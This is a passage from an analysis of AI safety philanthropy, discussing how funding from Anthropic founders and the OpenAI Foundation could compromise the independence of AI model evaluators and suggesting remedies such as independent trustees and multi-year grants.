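If Chuzeville is even roughly right, people and institutions connected to Anthropic and OpenAI will soon provide most of the money for AI safety. In the central version of Chuzeville's model, the Anthropic founders provide 54 per cent of the new money and the OpenAI Foundation the other 46 per cent. Some of this would go to organisations that test the two companies' AI models, investigate their accidents or argue for laws to control them.

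The older money is also linked to AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise.

Donors can influence an evaluator without making threats. If an evaluator is funded by shares in an AI company, reporting a serious fault in that company's model may reduce its own funding. Its director will know this and may soften a report without being asked. Funders may also prefer groups whose view of AI companies is close to their own, which would leave harsher critics too small to have much influence. One supporter of an international ban on superintelligent AI has accused grantmakers of neglecting that campaign because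 of their links to Anthropic. Grantmakers might also neglect it because they sincerely believe such a ban is out of reach. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, and that uncertainty harms evaluators because their findings are useful only if people trust them.

An evaluator may therefore be short of money even if the field has too much. For example, an evaluator might be able to use $20 million a year well but accept no more than half of its income from AI fortunes. If it can raise only $4 million elsewhere, its budget is limited to $8 million, however much the Anthropic founders would like to give. As with groups that limit Good Ventures' share of their income, each extra dollar from a donor with no stake in AI would let it accept another from the founders.

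Donors with AI fortunes can reduce the problem too. They could give the money to trustees they do not appoint or instruct, or sell their shares and donate the cash, so that the evaluator's income no longer depends on the company's success. They could also pay for five or ten years at once, which would let the evaluator publish a damaging report without worrying about next year's grant.
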